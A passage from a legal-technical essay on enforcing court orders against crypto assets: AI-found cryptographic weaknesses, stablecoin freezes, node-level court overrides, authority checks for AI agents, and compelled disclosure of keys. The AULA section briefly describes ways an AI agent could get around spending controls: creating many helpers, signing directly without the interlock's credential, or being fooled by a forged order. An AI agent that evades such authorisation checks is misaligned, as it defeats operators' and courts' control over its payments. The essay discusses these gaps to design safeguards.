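Technical control also depends on nobody being able to sign without the key. In ECDSA, this requires that nobody can compute the private key *d* from the public key *Q*. In 2026, AI gave people new reasons to worry about such assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented improved attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use. In October, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation warned that, in the worst case, AI might break wallet signatures within months. *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) reports that Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at Coinbase, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened.

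On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosing that each company had separately found flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are not new. According to the companies, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to publish. They also now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

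They did not name any algorithm, publish their methods or give exact dates of discovery. They also did not say how much computing power an attack would need, or whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that protect bitcoin.

Other information points towards elliptic curves, the mathematics that ECDSA uses. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people in a post to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another common system, was affected (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but did not say that anyone had broken them. On 8 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026)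 reported that the weakness did concern elliptic curves, but that this did not establish a breach of Bitcoin.

A weakness in one elliptic-curve system does not necessarily affect another. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the Ethereum Foundation urged people to withdraw funds from Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between deposits and withdrawals, because today's computers could attack the cryptography it uses. The foundation said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe.

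If someone found a practical way to compute *d* from *Q*, nodes would accept the resulting signatures as valid, and technical control would pass to anyone who had the method. A government could use it to carry out a court's order without the key holder's help, and a thief could use it to empty the same wallet. An attacker might also forge the signed command that lifts an agent's spending limit. The most exposed coins would be those at addresses whose public keys are already visible. Stone cites figures that put these at about 6.26 million bitcoin, or 31% of the supply.

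Networks can adopt new signature schemes only if the people who write and run the software agree. BIP-360, a draft proposal for Bitcoin, was not yet active in October. Owners would probably also have to move their coins to new addresses by signing with their old keys, which Yuen can't do. His legal title doesn't depend on whether the signature scheme is secure. If a stranger forged a signature and took the coins, Yuen could still claim to own them, but he would have to find and sue the stranger.

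## The case for building legal orders into wallets and networks

On this third view, designers should build wallets and networks so that a court order can take effect whether or not the key holder agrees. A court can't sign a transaction for a key holder, and by the time it finds someone who can, the money is often gone. A legislature could address both problems before a dispute arises by requiring someone to keep a technical means of carrying out lawful orders. The two largest stablecoins already have such an override, so there is some evidence of its effects.

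### How an issuer freezes a token

A stablecoin's smart contract keeps a table of how many tokens each address holds. To pay someone, a holder signs an instruction to the contract, and the blockchain's nodes check the signature as they would for any transaction. The contract then makes its own checks. With Circle's USDC, a transfer of *a* tokens from address *x* to address *y* succeeds only if:

- *x* is not on the blocklist
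- *y* is not on the blocklist
- *x* holds at least *a* tokens

If all three conditions hold, the contract subtracts *a* from one balance and adds it to the other. Otherwise it rejects the transfer. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* explains that a designated "blocklister" adds addresses to the list, and that Circle can also pause or upgrade the whole contract. After a freeze, the holder's private key still produces valid signatures, but the contract rejects transfers signed with it.

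Freezing tokens does not return them to the victim. Tether's token, USDT, also has a function that destroys the balance at a blocked address, and Tether can then create the same number of new tokens at another address. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* that Tether had also used this sequence to recover tokens that people had sent to unusable addresses, destroying about $24.8 million of USDT on Ethereum to do so.

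Circle says it can't do the same. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* describes a Wisconsin case in which a man lost about 381,000 USDC to a romance scam. Circle froze the tokens as soon as a county court ordered it to. A judge later signed a warrant telling Circle to invalidate them and issue the same amount to another wallet. Circle said it could not, and state prosecutors filed a complaint accusing it of intentionally disobeying the court. Circle can upgrade the contract, so it may have been able to add this function even if the contract lacked it at the time.

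Tether has frozen far more than Circle. On 12 November 2026 its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, put the total at over $7 billion in 73 countries, according to a Korean news report by 채 (2026), *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*. In April the company reported $4.4 billion, according to The Defiant's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*.

The total Circle has frozen is less certain. *StableAML* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of more than $1 billion, but two counts based on the public blocklist come to about a tenth of that. Wu and colleagues found $108 million frozen on Ethereum up to August 2025, and AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* gives roughly $109 million at 372 addresses by early 2026. The lower figure is more credible for that period because anyone can repeat the count. It is now out of date, since *How Circle and Tether Froze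 Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Circle froze another $823 million within days of the Binance theft in October.

A freeze can also come too late, because it is an ordinary transaction that must be processed before the holder's transfer. The computers that assemble each block can accept payment to put one transaction ahead of another. Tether's procedure makes it harder to freeze funds in time, because several people must approve a freeze and the first approval appears on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. Wu and colleagues found that holders had already emptied at least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses in their data. They found only nine last-minute races between a freeze and a transfer in almost eight years, but the median amount moved was $3.8 million.

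Far more USDT, about $1.55 billion, left these addresses between one day and three months before a freeze. Some of this was probably normal spending, because the method counts any burst of transfers that moved at least $1,000 and a tenth of the available balance.

A freeze also covers only the addresses on the list, and an AI agent can create new ones at almost no cost. When agents pool funds, however, a freeze can affect too many of them. If AgentBank's shared pool held USDC, blocking its address would stop every agent that used it, including those that had done nothing wrong.

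### What legislation requires

The American GENIUS Act, signed on 18 July 2025, makes this power a condition of issuing a payment stablecoin. An issuer must be technically able to comply with lawful orders, and must do so. The Act defines a lawful order as a final and valid one, issued under federal law by a court or authorised agency, that requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its tokens. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review or appeal. American exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company also can and will comply. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

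The definition may not cover a warrant under state law, like the one in Wisconsin. An issuer could also argue that an interim freezing order is not "final", although a theft victim needs an interim order first. The definition also mentions burning tokens but not issuing replacements to their owner.

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act is narrower. It requires anyone who sells or deploys a smart contract for carrying out a data-sharing agreement to include a way to stop or interrupt the contract. It might cover an agreement to share readings from a connected machine, but it does not cover an ordinary crypto wallet. It also does not require that a court be able to trigger the stop. The article began to apply on 12 September 2025, and two months later the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of a package to simplify digital rules.

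Both laws need a company to regulate. A similar rule for bitcoin would have to change which transactions the nodes accept.

### Nodes that obey courts

Jurat is software designed to do this. According to Coinlive, each side in a lawsuit gives the court a hash, a short code computed from the details of the action it wants the network to take. Changing any detail, such as the destination address, changes the hash. The judge includes the chosen hash in the ruling, and nodes running Jurat's software carry out the matching action.

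On such a network, a transfer would be valid if it had either the key holder's signature or a court's approval. If Bitcoin's nodes worked this way, a final judgment for Yuen could return his coins even if nobody knew the seed phrase any more. Jurat's founder, Mike Kanovitz, similarly argues that some people who oppose enforcement on a blockchain would change their minds if they were hacked or lost their keys.

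Coinlive reported in 2023 that a US District Court had used Jurat to lock several sanctioned people out of their crypto accounts because of their links to North Korea's weapons programme. The article does not name the case or the network, and it describes locking accounts, not recovering assets. The order could have worked only on a network whose nodes had installed Jurat. Bitcoin's nodes have not, so the order would not have affected any bitcoin those people held.

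Nodes on some other networks can also freeze funds. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a survey of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 had active functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with minor changes. Jurat differs in that a court triggers the freeze, while elsewhere the people who run the network usually decide.

### Checking an AI agent's authority before it acts

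An issuer can block an agent's payment but doesn't know what the operator authorised the agent to buy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that checks whether an action is authorised before the agent takes it. In this system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an operator registers each agent, links it to a legally responsible person, and attaches contracts or policies that pair ordinary legal wording with clauses that software can evaluate.

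Suppose a company allows its agent to spend up to $500 on data from suppliers that are not under sanctions. A purchase would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes to pay a supplier $400.
2. A "legal interlock" checks the proposal against the company's terms and any legislation or court decisions they refer to.
3. The interlock allows or denies the payment and records its verdict.
4. If it allows the payment, the agent can show the supplier a signed credential. If it denies the payment, the agent has no credential to show for it.
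5. The supplier checks the credential before accepting the payment.

A court order could be added to this system as a new rule for the interlock to apply. A court could also order whoever controls the agent's registration to revoke the agent's authority, and the revocation would spread to every interlock holding a credential derived from that authority.

Agents may delegate work to other agents, and Gong points out that somebody then has to establish whether each step stayed within the original mandate. AULA deals with this by allowing an agent to pass on only the authority it has, or less. If *A*₀ is the first agent's authority and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the authorities further down the chain, then

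*A*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀.

An agent that may spend $500 therefore can't create a helper that may spend $600. It might still create ten helpers that may each spend $500, unless the system also tracks their combined spending. AULA can compare records across agents to find transactions that break a rule only when added together, but for most kinds of event it does this afterwards.

For high-stakes acts, several interlocks can each hold part of the credential. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a tiger-shaped bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half with the ruler's before mobilising fifty or more armoured troops, unless beacon fires signalled an emergency.

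AULA's main weakness for wallets is that a blockchain doesn't check the credential. An agent that can use its private key directly can pay any supplier that doesn't ask for the credential. To prevent this, the wallet would have to require the interlock's approval before signing. The interlock can also work from a saved copy of its rules during an outage, when it may not have received notice that a court has revoked the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical testing among the open questions.

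*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that agents themselves check whether their instructions are legal. It argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design agents to obey the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse, for example, an instruction to break a core part of criminal law. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think AI models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They also propose placing legal duties directly on agents.

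An agent designed this way should refuse to move money covered by a freezing order even though it could sign the transaction. It could also consider a borrower's reasons for not paying, which Szabo's car lock cannot do. But it might misunderstand the law, or someone might persuade it that a forged court order is real. Blycha and colleagues say their system does not depend on the agent being well aligned, because the interlock's verdict binds it from outside. That works well for a $500 limit. For a standard such as fiduciary duty, the interlock would use software that interprets language and could make similar mistakes.

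### Who else could use the override

Like any technical stop, an override can be stolen. In October 2024, attackers compromised the hardware wallets of people who held signing keys for Radiant Capital, a lending service, and took about $50 million. A council that could pause the service with a separate set of privileged keys stopped the theft about two hours after it began, according to Elem and Talmon, and Radiant removed the compromised signers that evening.

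Issuers also freeze assets without any public legal order. Of the 2,113 frozen addresses that Wu and colleagues examined, 41 matched the US sanctions list and another 139 appeared in published court cases. Sealed orders or requests from foreign police may explain many of the others. Tether (2026) says its $344 million freeze in April followed information from several US authorities. In November it announced a task force with the blockchain Tron and the analytics firm Chainalysis that aims to freeze criminal money before victims report a loss. Freezing early could protect people whom a court would help too late, but it can't be justified as merely carrying out lawful orders, because a company decides to freeze the money before a court does.

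A repressive state's own courts could issue the order, so the state might not need to steal or bypass anything. In November 2020, at the central bank's request, a Nigerian court froze bank accounts linked to protests against police brutality. A smart contract can check that the right official signed an order but not whether the order is just. If a network reliably enforces court orders, its users depend more on those courts being independent.

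Two courts may also claim the same override. In November 2026, an Abu Dhabi court ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep tokens stolen from Binance frozen, as CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports. Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department asked the same month for permanent forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC from that theft. Circle can obey both courts while the tokens stay frozen. If an American court ordered it to hand over their value while the Abu Dhabi order still applied, Circle might have to disobey one of the courts.

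Conflicting rulings would be a worse problem for Jurat. Coinlive treats them as a procedural matter that courts can resolve, but nodes need a rule, fixed in advance, for which court has priority. If some nodes followed one court and some followed another, their records would differ on who held the coins.

### Safeguards and their record

The designers' first reply is to require several people to approve an override. Elem and Talmon compared 52 interventions, mostly responses to hacks. A fixed group of key holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes, a delegated council in 60 to 90 minutes, and a full vote in days or weeks. Councils had a higher success rate than key holders, 54% against 38%, but the groups dealt with different incidents, so the figures don't show that councils are better at stopping thefts.

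Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as an expected cost:

*C* + Σ *p*ₕ(*TD*ₕ + *B*)

Here *C* is the cost of somebody having the power at all, *p*ₕ is the probability of an incident of type *h*, *T* is the time needed to contain it, *D*ₕ is the rate at which it causes losses, and *B* is the disruption to everyone else. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a hack that costs $2 million an hour. If key holders can stop it an hour sooner than a council can, their speed is worth $200,000 a year on average. Giving them the power makes sense only if the expected annual losses from added theft and abuse are less than that.

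*C* is hard to estimate. Elem and Talmon base it on a project's market value and the mood of online discussions about it, so their estimate could miss the harm to one person whose money is wrongly frozen.

Designers can also limit an override's scope or duration. In the same data, interventions aimed at particular accounts or functions contained losses about as well as broader ones. Time limits have a clearer drawback. At Balancer, a trading service, the team's power to pause a pool expired after a fixed period. When attackers exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools but not those whose period had ended.

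Delay makes more sense for cancelling tokens than for freezing them. An issuer could freeze an address at once and wait for a full hearing before destroying the balance. American forfeiture proceedings over frozen USDC already follow roughly this order. Tether's practice is less cautious, or at least less visible. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025.

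Owners can appeal a freeze, but there is little evidence that appeals work. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets, including a smart contract that moved assets between blockchains, because of a sealed lawsuit in a New York federal court. AMLBot argues that a manual check would have caught the mistake. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026) reports that Circle restored access to one wallet on about 25 March. Circle's policy allows it to reverse a court-ordered freeze once a court or authority formally confirms that the order no longer applies. An owner who can't see the sealed case may struggle to get that confirmation.

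Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it has blocked, according to EMM Legal. This could mean that it rarely makes mistakes or that few people manage to challenge them.

### Moving to assets without an override

People who fear a freeze can hold a different asset. After the Binance theft, the hackers exchanged about $234 million of USDT for TRX, Tron's own coin, before Tether froze what was left in two of their wallets. Invezz's *It's time to go beyond the password*, a promotional article, predicts a split between assets that comply with outside orders and assets that resist them. It features Neyro, a trading platform for AI agents. Neyro's co-founder presents its lack of a back door as an advantage.

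So far, many criminals still use tokens that an issuer can freeze. 채 cites TRM Labs' finding that 34 casinos around Sihanoukville, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds, received $1.07 billion in crypto between January and early September 2026. USDT on Tron made up 99.9% of it. TRM Labs attributes Tron's popularity there to low fees and a market large enough to trade in easily. In Wu and colleagues' data, people moving money before a freeze sent about $309 million to exchanges that comply with regulations and $40 million to services that hide the money's origin.

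An operator faces a similar choice when picking a currency for an AI agent. If sellers began to accept bitcoin as readily as USDC, operators who wanted to avoid a freeze would have little reason to keep using a token that Circle can block.

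## Can a court make someone hand over a key?

An operator who keeps an agent's money in bitcoin instead of USDC avoids the issuer's freeze, but a judge can still direct an order at whoever has the private key. Key compulsion is a legal order that a person disclose or use a key or password. A court's ability to reach an asset depends on such orders when the asset has no issuer, custodian or override and officers haven't found a copy of the key.

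Most of the law comes from cases about locked phones and computers. Police have a warrant to search the device but can't open it, so they ask a court to make the owner help. In the United States, the owner may reply that this would breach the Fifth Amendment, under which nobody can be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself".

### The strongbox and the safe

The privilege against self-incrimination covers only communications that are compelled, incriminating and testimonial. A communication is testimonial if it states or implies a fact. The authorities can make a suspect give blood or try on a shirt, however damaging the result, because neither act does this. People can also rely on the privilege in a civil case if an answer might help a prosecutor, although the court may hold their silence against them. A theft victim could therefore win a judgment against a defendant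 who stays silent, but still not get the key.

The usual comparison comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Doe v. United States* (1988). A grand jury was investigating a man for fraud and unreported income, and banks in the Cayman Islands and Bermuda would not release records without their customer's consent. Prosecutors wanted him to sign a form authorising the banks to disclose any accounts he might have. The court held that a judge could make him sign because the form asserted no fact, not even that he had accounts. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, wrote that the government can sometimes force a person to surrender the key to a strongbox but not to reveal the combination to a wall safe. The majority accepted the distinction but thought signing was more like surrendering the key.

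On this test, a crypto private key can count as either a key or a combination, depending on how it is kept. A seed phrase on paper is an object its owner can surrender, but a memorised phrase resembles the combination because the owner has to express what they know.

Under the act-of-production doctrine, handing over documents can amount to admitting that they exist, that the person has them and that they are authentic. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Fisher v. United States* (1976), where the tax authorities wanted working papers that accountants had prepared and taxpayers had passed to their lawyers. The privilege against self-incrimination did not cover the contents, because nobody had forced the accountants to write the papers. The doctrine didn't help the taxpayers either. The government already knew that the papers existed and where they were, which made those facts a "foregone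 conclusion", and it could authenticate the papers through the accountants.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the doctrine did protect Webster Hubbell, a lawyer who had pleaded guilty to fraud and promised to help a further investigation. Prosecutors demanded 11 broad categories of documents from him, gave him immunity, and then used the 13,120 pages he produced to charge him with new crimes. They could not show that they had already known of the documents. Stevens, now writing for the majority, compared gathering them for prosecutors to telling an inquisitor the combination to a safe, and the court threw out the charges.

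Prosecutors can overcome the privilege by offering enough immunity. The person must then comply, but the government can't use what it learns against them, directly or indirectly, in a criminal case. Partial immunity isn't enough. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* describes a federal case in which prosecutors promised not to use a man's act of decrypting his hard drives against him but kept the right to use the files. An appeals court ruled that he didn't have to decrypt them.

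Full immunity can ruin a prosecution, but it does less harm when the aim is to recover money. The statute restricts the use of compelled information in criminal cases, so a civil claim to the coins is still possible. But a theft victim can't grant immunity and would have to persuade prosecutors to seek it.

### How much must the police already know?

Someone who enters a correct passcode implies that they know it. They may also imply that the files on the device exist and belong to them. American courts disagree about which of these facts must be a foregone conclusion before a judge can compel the person to unlock the device.

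In Massachusetts, a court can order a suspect to enter a passcode if the government proves that the suspect knows it. In *Commonwealth v. Jones* (2019), Dennis Jones was carrying a locked phone when police arrested him on sex-trafficking charges. He had earlier given police its number as his own, and a witness had contacted him on it. The state's highest court held that entering the passcode would reveal to the government only that he knew it. The court required proof beyond reasonable doubt that a suspect knows the passcode, because of the risk to people who don't.

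New Jersey's Supreme Court reached a similar result by four votes to three in *State v. Andrews* (2020). Robert Andrews, a sheriff's officer, was accused of warning a drug suspect about police surveillance. The majority agreed that disclosing a passcode is testimonial, but found that the state could show that the passcodes existed and that Andrews had used the phones, and that a passcode is proved genuine when it unlocks the phone. The majority added that the state also knew enough about the phones' contents.

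The Illinois Supreme Court went further on weaker evidence in *The People of the State of Illinois v. Keiron K. Sneed* (2023). Police suspected Sneed of using a phone to photograph and deposit two forged Dairy Queen paychecks, for $274.33 and $423.22. He had the phone when they arrested him and gave its number on a bond form. A detective testified that he was "hoping to find" a photograph of the checks but did not know whether one existed. The court applied the exception to the passcode rather than the phone's contents, and let the state compel Sneed to enter it.

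Sneed would probably have won in Indiana. *Seo v. State* (2020), from the Indiana Office of Court Services, reproduces much of the ruling on Katelin Seo, whom a judge had held in contempt for refusing to unlock her iPhone. The state Supreme Court reversed the contempt order. It reasoned that even if police had proved she knew the passcode, they hadn't shown that any particular files existed or that she possessed them. The detective had confirmed that he would be looking for whatever incriminating evidence he could find. The court also doubted that an exception developed for specific business papers should apply to something that holds as much as a phone, but it did not rule that out.

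In *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the foregone conclusion exception does not apply to compelled passwords. Police suspected Joseph Davis of sharing child abuse images, and his computer had a 64-character password. The court refused to apply the exception even though Davis had told agents that they all knew what was on the computer, which would seem to make its contents close to a foregone conclusion. Utah's Supreme Court also refused to apply the exception in *State v. Valdez* (2023), where police had asked a suspect to tell them his passcode. It treated a spoken passcode as ordinary testimony and held that the exception applies only to acts of production.

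The dispute is largely about what the privilege is meant to protect. If it protects only the fact communicated, the Massachusetts rule is logical, because a warrant already gives police the right to search the files. Critics answer that the state wants a passcode only for the files it unlocks. Law Journal Newsletters (2021) argues that the New Jersey approach stretches a narrow exception to nearly everyone who owns a phone, since the state can usually prove that an owner knows the passcode. The digital rights group EFF made a similar argument in support of Seo. Justice Massa, one of the dissenters in her case, called the question "the closest of close calls" and would have decided it for the state.

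Federal appeals courts also disagree about fingerprints, which should be an easier case because they are physical. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit compared a compelled thumbprint to a blood sample, because unlocking a phone with it takes no thought. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that a man who unlocked a phone for FBI agents had revealed that he controlled it and knew which finger would open it. The Federalist Society article predicts that the Supreme Court will resolve the conflict.

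The US Supreme Court has not yet resolved either split. It declined to hear Andrews's case in 2021. In *UT v. Valdez Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), the Utah Attorney General asked it to decide whether disclosing a passcode with "no substantive meaning" is testimonial. Rokita and Barta (2024) supported the request on behalf of Indiana in *Brief of Indiana and 16 Other States as Amici Curiae*, despite the Indiana ruling for Seo. In January 2026 the court agreed to hear a case about phone location data, but it limited the case to the Fourth Amendment, which covers searches, according to MLex's *US Supreme Court grants cert to review Google geofence case* (2026). American courts therefore still differ on whether they can compel someone to give up a passcode.

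### Britain makes refusal a crime

Under section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, British police can serve a notice, usually with a judge's permission, requiring a person to make encrypted information readable or disclose the key. Section 53 makes it a crime to knowingly disobey, so police do not have to rely on contempt. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. The law presumes that someone who once had a key still has it, but if they produce enough evidence that they have lost it, prosecutors must disprove this beyond reasonable doubt.

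The English Court of Appeal gave the privilege against self-incrimination little scope in *R v S and A* (2008). It compared an encryption key to the key to a locked drawer, which exists whether or not the suspect cooperates. The suspect's knowledge of the key might itself be incriminating, but the court thought a trial judge could deal with any unfairness by excluding evidence of that knowledge.

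Section 49 is less useful for wallets than for phones because it excludes any key that is intended only for making electronic signatures and has never been used for anything else. A Bitcoin private key only makes signatures, so under the Act's wording, a notice probably can't require its disclosure. Police could still seek the password to an encrypted file containing the key.

A claimant like Yuen can instead rely on the Theft Act 1968 and the Fraud Act 2006. In English civil cases about recovering property, defendants can't refuse to answer on the ground that their answers might incriminate them in offences under those Acts. In return, prosecutors can't use the answers to convict them of those offences. An English judge can therefore order a suspected thief to disclose a seed phrase where an American defendant might be able to stay silent. Someone who refuses is in contempt and can be jailed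 for up to two years.

### What refusal costs

A court jails someone for civil contempt to make them obey, and must let them go if they do. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant suspected of possessing child abuse images, went to jail in September 2015 for failing to decrypt two hard drives. He said he had forgotten the passwords. The judge didn't believe him, partly because his sister said she had seen him enter them from memory. In February 2020, the Third Circuit ordered his release, with the drives still encrypted. It applied a federal statute that sets an 18-month limit on confining a witness for refusing to give "testimony or other information".

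That limit doesn't protect everyone who defies a court. Martin Armstrong, a financier, spent about seven years in jail after failing to hand over gold, rare coins and other assets worth about $15 million that belonged to companies he had run. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that the 18-month limit did not entitle him to release. State courts have their own rules. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for not returning $2.5 million that a divorce court believed he had hidden abroad. A judge released him in 2009 after concluding that more time in jail would not make him comply. Both men said they didn't have the assets.

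German prosecutors had less leverage over a man from Kempten in Bavaria who had secretly used other people's computers to mine bitcoin. According to Inquirer Technology's *Police seize $60 million of bitcoin! Now, where's the password?* (2021), they had confiscated more than 1,700 bitcoin but could not get into the wallet. For the mining, the man served a sentence that the South China Morning Post puts at about two years. He never gave up the password. "Perhaps he doesn't know," a prosecutor said. Because German law does not let the state force suspects to help convict themselves, prosecutors asked for the password but no court tried to compel him to disclose it.

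The American case closest to an ordinary crypto dispute involved Frank Ahlgren, an investor imprisoned for tax fraud on his bitcoin sales. Rahman reports in *Convicted Bitcoin investor must reveal access codes to assets worth millions* that a federal judge ordered Ahlgren in 2025 to disclose his passcodes, identify the devices that held them and list all his cryptocurrency accounts. Prosecutors were looking for at least 1,287 bitcoin that he had moved in 2020. The order covered about $124 million in digital assets, while he owed about $1.1 million in restitution. The case shows that a judge will demand keys to enforce a debt, but an order to disclose them does not ensure payment.

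These cases make compulsion look weaker than it probably is, because a man who spends 14 years in jail makes the news and people who hand over a password after a lawyer explains contempt rarely do. Still, the threat of prison is a weaker incentive when the sum is large. If an English court finds that someone holds the keys to £160 million in bitcoin, and that person serves the maximum two years and somehow keeps the coins, they will have gained £80 million for each year in prison. They would still owe the money and would have trouble spending it openly, and the court could punish them again for disobeying a new order. Refusing would not be worth it for a debtor with £50,000 and a job.

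### Disclosing a key or using it

Courts can also order the holder to sign a transfer without revealing the key. Wyoming's legislators prefer this approach. Blockchain Commons' *Private Key Disclosure* gives the text of an early bill. Under that bill, nobody would have to disclose a private key in a civil or similar proceeding unless a public key could not provide the information needed, but a court could still order someone to hand over the asset itself. A later version passed the state Senate by 31 votes to none and the House by 41 to 13, and took effect in July 2023.

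Much of the argument for the law is that a private key is easy to copy. A court can return a strongbox key, but nobody can be sure that a clerk or a hacker hasn't copied a seed phrase. The phrase may also control far more assets than the case involves. One legislator imagined a court assistant losing $8 billion in bitcoin over a $100,000 judgment. If the key belongs to a multi-signature wallet, disclosing it puts other people's money at risk. A key may also serve as someone's digital identity.

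A court can avoid most of these problems by ordering a transfer instead of disclosure of the key. If the order names the amount and the destination, the debtor can pay the judgment by signing one transaction. A debtor who discloses the key still has a copy, so the recipient must move the coins before the debtor does.

Disclosure is more useful when the court doesn't know where the assets are. One seed phrase can generate many addresses, and a transfer order covers only those the claimant has found. The court could order the debtor to list the rest, but the list would be testimony in the ordinary sense, which would raise the problems of compelled testimony in an American court.

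The Fifth Amendment also applies differently to a transfer order. The form in Doe was worded so that signing it admitted nothing, but a valid signature on a Bitcoin transaction proves that the defendant could control the address. The public ledger already shows what the address holds, so courts mostly don't need to decide whether police must know what is inside, the question that divided Indiana from Illinois. They still need to decide whether the claimant or the state can prove by other evidence that the defendant can sign. If exchange records and tracing prove it, the signature adds little, and the exception should apply in courts that follow Fisher. In a case like Yuen's, where nobody has proved who can sign, an American defendant would have a stronger claim to the privilege.

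The 18-month limit may also matter for someone who won't reveal a seed phrase, because it covers people who withhold testimony or information. Armstrong's case suggests that someone who won't hand over an asset can be jailed for much longer.

### When the key belongs to a company's agent

An AI agent has no Fifth Amendment privilege, but a judge can't jail it either, so the order has to go to its operator. The operator is in one respect easier to compel than a person with a memorised phrase, because software that signs payments all day needs a key that a machine can access. The operator therefore can't keep the only copy in their head, and officers who seize the machine may find the key themselves.

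If the operator is a company, it has no privilege against self-incrimination under American law. *A Sketch of Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection* (Doyle, 2004) lists among the requirements for the privilege that the claim be personal. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if doing so incriminates the employee, although the government can't tell a jury who produced them. This rule should cover a key stored in the company's files.

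A court may not be able to make an employee reveal a key that they have memorised. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the court held that a union official who had to produce records could not be made to testify about where missing ones were. A federal judge in Pennsylvania applied similar reasoning to passcodes in *SEC v. Huang* (2015). The SEC wanted two former bank employees to unlock phones that the bank owned, but the employees had chosen the passcodes and the bank had no record of them. The judge treated the passcodes as the employees' own thoughts and refused to order the employees to reveal them. If the only copy of the recovery phrase for a company's agents' wallets is in one engineer's memory, a court could therefore find that it can't easily get the phrase from anyone.

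A legislature could reduce this problem before a dispute starts. In Hubbell, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that people can't use the privilege against self-incrimination to avoid complying with a regulatory regime whose purpose is unrelated to enforcing criminal law. A licensing rule might require operators to record who can sign for each agent and to maintain a working way to transfer its funds. An operator who accepted a licence on those terms would have trouble objecting later. A rule written mainly to help prosecutors would be easier to challenge.

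### An operator who really cannot comply

If a court orders an operator to disclose a key sealed inside protected hardware, the operator can truthfully say that it's impossible. American courts accept present inability as a defence to civil contempt, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Rylander* (1983), but the person who raises it has to produce evidence. An operator could probably do this with technical records from the hardware, whereas Rawls had no comparable evidence for his claim that he had forgotten a password.

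The harder issue is that the operator chose the arrangement. Courts have dealt with this in cases about offshore trusts designed so that their creator loses power over them as soon as a judge intervenes. Stephan Lawrence, a trader, moved about $7 million into such a trust shortly before arbitrators awarded the bank Bear Stearns $20.4 million against him. When a court ordered him to bring the money back, he said he no longer could. The Eleventh Circuit held in *In re Lawrence* (2002) that people who are responsible for their own inability to comply can't use it as a defence.

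The Ninth Circuit was more cautious in *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999). A couple lost their position as trustees of their Cook Islands trust when an American court ordered them to return the money. The judges suspected that the couple had always intended to be unable to comply, but upheld the contempt finding because the couple still had power over the trust in another role. They left open whether people who really could not comply would have a defence if they had deliberately caused that inability.

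So an operator who seals a key can't count on impossibility as a defense, at least in courts that follow Lawrence. The timing and reason would matter. Sealing a key before any dispute, to stop employees from stealing the money, is an ordinary security measure, and a judge might hesitate to treat it like Lawrence's trust. Sealing it after a claimant's letter arrives looks much worse. Sealing it after a court order could be criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience whether or not the person can still comply.

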